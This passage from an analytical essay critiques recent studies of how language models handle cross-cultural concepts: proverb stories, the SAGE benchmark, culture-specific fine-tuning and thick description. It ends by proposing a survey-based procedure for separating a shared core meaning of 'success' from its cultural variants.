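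One pair of stories is based on the proverb "More haste, less speed" and its Italian counterpart, "Affrettati con calma" ("hurry calmly"). In the English story, Mia rushes to a job interview without her CV and phone, has to go back for them, and arrives exhausted. In the Italian story, Samantha does well serving customers in a busy café because she works quickly but deliberately. Both stories recommend calm, but the English one does so through a woman's failure and the Italian one through a woman's success.

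Alshaalan and colleagues conclude that translation largely preserves a proverb's lesson but changes the characters, their roles and their power. If so, models keep something like a concept's content separate from its cultural story. The evidence does not fully support their conclusion, for several reasons.

#### Whether the lesson survives

All the stories come from one template, which specifies 120 to 200 words and a one-sentence moral, so two stories could have similar embeddings without teaching the same lesson. Stories by different models had similarities between 0.78 and 0.88, but the researchers give no baseline similarity for stories about unrelated proverbs. Such a baseline can be high, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with metaphors.

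Alshaalan and colleagues present their published examples as cases where a proverb's meaning survives, but the examples also raise doubts about this. Given "Ignorance is bliss", one model wrote about an entrepreneur who learns that ignoring the risks of her AI system can have serious consequences, which is nearly the opposite of the proverb. The Arabic proverb "The dogs bark, but the caravan moves on" is about persisting despite criticism, but the story generated from it is about a traveller who adopts a puppy that later protects his caravan, with the moral that unexpected companions can help us. The story generated from the German counterpart is about a romance writer who keeps writing although he can never be with the reader he has met. A reader who saw only these two stories would probably not guess that they came from the same proverb.

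#### Whether agency and power change

The most striking figure is that agency changed in 96% of pairs. It comes from 500 of the 6,346 pairs, which the researchers selected with this score:

$$\text{similarity}+0.02\,\text{EntityShift}+0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{Power}}|+0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{Agent}}|+0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{Patient}}|$$

EntityShift measures how far the characters and other entities differ, and the last two terms measure changes among those who act and those who are acted on. A pair with a similarity of 0.95 and no other change would score 0.95. A pair with a similarity of 0.86 and a change of 0.3 among those who act would score 1.01 and rank higher. Pairs in which agency changed therefore tend to rank higher, so a change in most of the top 500 is to be expected. Alshaalan and colleagues use these pairs to find examples, which is reasonable, but the 96% isn't an estimate for the whole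 collection.

Across all the stories, the power of those who act did not change significantly (p = 0.65). The power of those who are acted on fell significantly, but a p-value doesn't measure the size of the drop.

The power score is a problem for studying leadership because "leader" is one of the words that define power. Suppose "leader" and "manager" each have a similarity of 0.8 to the other words for power and 0.7 to the words for weakness. "Manager" then scores 0.8 − 0.7, or 0.10, while "leader" scores (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 − 0.7, or 0.17, only because it is also compared with itself. More importantly, the formula treats leadership as similar to dominance and control from the start, so it is poorly suited to detecting when a community's stories present a good leader as someone who serves others.

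The changes may also have little to do with culture, because any change in a prompt can give a story new characters. Each model always chose its most probable next word, so a given prompt produces the same story every time, and the researchers could not compare repeated runs. A fairer test would reword the English proverb as "haste makes waste" and check whether the new story is closer to the original English story than the Italian one is.

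In the published examples, the new settings don't clearly belong to the new languages either. The Portuguese version of "Ignorance is bliss" led to a story about Kaito, an artist in Tokyo. The main prompt also asked for a "culturally neutral" story, which discourages the differences the study was meant to detect. With a freer prompt, the stories in each pair differed more. As Alshaalan and colleagues acknowledge, nobody from the cultures concerned judged whether the stories seemed authentic. Having readers write down the lesson of each story would have tested the main claim more directly than embeddings can.

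### Shared concepts with and without cultural hints

*Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts with concepts that cultural scholars had already described. Its benchmark, SAGE, has 210 "core concepts" and 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish. Four experts sorted the relations between Chinese and Spanish concepts into three kinds. Some concepts correspond fully. Others overlap, such as the Chinese *guójiā*, which can correspond to either *nación* (nation) or *estado* (state). A few have no counterpart, such as *yuan*, which the researchers caution against simply equating with *destino* (destiny).

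Their discussion of justice shows how hard this sorting can be. They write that justice may call up the Confucian idea of *li*, which stresses harmony and ritual propriety, while in Islamic cultures it is closer to *adalat*, which suggests divine fairness and legal correctness. But translators usually render *li* as "ritual" or "propriety". It could be a Chinese conception of justice or a different concept that helps keep order in some of the same ways. An expert has to decide which it is before anyone can write a question about it.

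The questions describe a situation, such as a conversation at a festival or an art exhibition, without naming the concept. In some runs, the prompt also included a one-sentence definition of the concept or a detailed explanation of how cultures differ over it. The table shows some average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model and language | No hint | Definition | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
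| GPT-4o, Chinese | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o, Spanish | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Chinese | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Spanish | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B, Chinese | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B, Chinese | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

In one passage, the article gives GPT-4o's highest Spanish score as 0.86. On questions about ethics and values, GPT-4o's Chinese score rose from 0.46 without a hint to 0.79 with a definition and 0.86 with an explanation.

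Guo and colleagues conclude that models often have the relevant cultural knowledge but don't apply it unless the prompt points to it. This fits GPT-4o's answers about pumpkins in Japan. But a detailed explanation of a cultural difference may contain the answer, in which case a high score shows only that the model can find it in the prompt.

In Chinese, a one-sentence definition alone accounted for 0.44 of GPT-4o's total gain of 0.50, perhaps because the model could supply the local details once it had been told which concept was involved. The definition was not enough for DeepSeek-R1, which gained only 0.09 from it and another 0.36 from the explanation.

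Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with culture. About a fifth of the questions are true-or-false, so a model could score about 0.10 by guessing on those and getting everything else wrong. Llama 3 8B scored no better than that in Chinese. Guo and colleagues count a missing answer as wrong, so a hint could raise a score just by getting the model to answer.

The benchmark can't show whether justice has a universal core, because its design counts an option as wrong when the speaker assumes that everyone understands a symbol in the same way. That assumption is often mistaken, but a model that found common ground between two ideas of justice might also choose such an option.

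### Training on stories as well as surveys

If stories contain something that ratings leave out, a model should learn more about a culture from both than from ratings alone. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Surveys to Narratives* by training separate versions of three models for each of ten cultures. Some versions learned only from World Values Survey answers. Others also learned from Wikipedia articles about the culture, from NormAd (a collection of everyday situations that illustrate social norms), or from both. They then tested how well each version recognised offensive language in all ten cultures.

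Ideally, the Korean version would do best on Korean texts and the Turkish one on Turkish texts. The researchers measured this with a cultural distinctiveness score:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

*M<sub>j,i</sub>* is the score that the version trained for culture *j* gets on texts from culture *i*. If the Turkish version gets 24 on Turkish texts and the best of the ten versions gets 30, Turkish contributes 24/30, or 0.8.

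| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

In Adilazuarda and colleagues' tests, adding narratives raised distinctiveness for all three models only when the narratives came from NormAd alone, and for two of the models the gain was 0.02. Adding Wikipedia as well cancelled the improvement. These results don't support their claim that adding narratives consistently improves distinctiveness. NormAd also raised Llama's score for recognising offensive language from 29.6 to 40.9 out of 100, but Gemma's and Qwen's scores hardly changed.

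The distinctiveness score, *D*, also has a serious flaw, because a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the versions are more distinct. If training had no effect and all ten versions were identical, each would equal the best score on every test, and *D* would be 1, the same as for ten perfectly specialised versions. And a model may learn what offends people in Korea without learning what they mean by success.

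*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) instead uses simulated conversations in which models play people in various social situations. It reports that training on these conversations brought several models closer to the values of different cultures. This method avoids the shortage of written stories, but because models wrote the conversations, the conversations probably repeat narratives that are already common in the models' output. Researchers have not yet run the most relevant experiment, which would train one model on people's ratings of success and another on their stories about successful relatives, then ask both models what success is.

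### Whether meaning exists outside its context

The discussion so far has assumed that a value term's content can, at least in principle, be stated apart from the stories around it. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, argue that human meaning exists only in context. They build on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who contrasted thin description, which records what people do, with thick description, which interprets what it means to them. Their main example is the Kula ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous seas in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A list of the exchanges would not explain the practice. The objects mattered as signs of achievement and standing, and to understand why, you have to know the islanders' way of life.

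On this view, an explication of "success" is a thin description that would omit what matters most about success, just as a list of exchanges would omit what mattered about the armbands. Kommers and colleagues also reject the idea that a symbol must have one right interpretation. A thumbs-up signals approval in Western countries and is an insult in parts of the Middle East and Africa, and looking for a common core in the two meanings would be pointless.

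Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because Kommers and colleagues explicitly set aside the ordinary meanings of words and write about what symbols and experiences signify to a community. A Trobriand armband can have extraordinary significance even though the word for it just means "armband". Researchers could describe the word's meaning with NSM and the armband's significance with thick description.

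Content and cultural story are harder to separate in value terms, because approval is part of the word's meaning. "Success" could be more like "armband" or more like a thumbs-up. People from different countries seem able to disagree about success, which suggests that the word has some common content. If a Canadian and a Ghanaian used it in entirely different ways, one could not tell the other that he was wrong about who had succeeded, because they would be talking about different things.

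That argument doesn't require one core for all cultures. Speakers in country A might use their word for people who reach their aims and are respected, speakers in country B for people who are respected and live in comfort, and speakers in country C for people who live in comfort and reach their aims. Any two countries then share a feature that their speakers can argue about, but no feature appears in all three. Gallie's account of "democracy" is closer to this picture than to an explication. Lewis and colleagues found that languages differ less in how they relate words within a topic than in how they relate words from different topics. That fits either picture, because similar relations between neighbouring words don't show that a word has a common definition across languages.

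The safest conclusion is that the core researchers find for a concept depends on which languages they compare. They can find out what English and Hindi speakers both require of a successful person, but the answer may change when they add Akan speakers. Nobody has yet shown that success has a culture-free core, and comparing two languages could not show it.

Kommers and colleagues still suggest using language models, which would write detailed coding guides for each new subject, with a verbal description of what to look for and a scale from, say, 0 to 3, while human coders check a sample. They also warn that a system might apply one culture's standard while appearing to respect context, or change people's ideas by sorting them into its categories. A core definition of success written by a model trained mostly on English would carry both risks.

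### A procedure for splitting an answer

Suppose a model answers "What is success?" with a story about Maria, who leaves her village, builds a business and buys her parents a house. The following procedure combines the substitution test from NSM with the comparisons missing from the proverb study:

1. Collect many answers, using several wordings of the question in each language and several runs of each wording.
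2. Have speakers of each language separately break the answers into short claims in simple words.
3. Ask people in each group whether Maria would still be successful if each claim were false.
4. Compare the difference between the groups with the difference between random halves of each group.
5. Put claims that both groups require in the core, claims that only one requires among the variants, and claims that neither requires in the story.
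6. Count how often the model's default answers include each variant.

The figures in this example are invented.

| Claim | Group A requires it | Group B requires it | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something that someone wanted came about | 91% | 88% | Core |
| Maria brought it about herself | 78% | 35% | Variant |
| Her parents live better because of it | 14% | 72% | Variant |
| She left her village | 3% | 6% | Story |

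If random halves of each group differ by about ten points, the gaps of 43 and 58 points in the middle rows are too large to be chance. If a model's answers in both languages usually include the second claim and leave out the third, those answers would then favour group A's conception of success. Similarity scores can't show this because they don't identify which claim is missing.

The third step depends on a translation of "successful". If group B's nearest word means "comfortable", the researchers will be asking about a different concept. They can try several candidate words and see whether the results agree, but that won't help with a concept like *yuan* if the other language has no good candidate.

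People also use value terms to persuade. Someone may say that a rich man who neglected his children was "not truly successful". She may be reporting what the word means to her, or she may accept that he was successful and want others to admire him less. Asking her what most people around her would call him may help distinguish the two, although the US Success Index suggests that Americans would answer with a definition that few of them hold.

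The results also depend on which claims the coders notice. A coder who assumes that people judge their own success may never write down the claim that Maria's neighbours respect her, and then nobody will be asked about it. So speakers of each language should do the splitting, and a model shouldn't do it alone.

In some communities, people may judge success by comparing a person with someone everyone knows, perhaps a grandmother who raised six children and ran a market stall, rather than by checking separate claims about the person. They would find it odd to be asked whether she would still count as successful without the stall, because hers is the life they measure others against. Their concept of success can't be separated from her story, so a thick description of her life would explain it better than a table of percentages.
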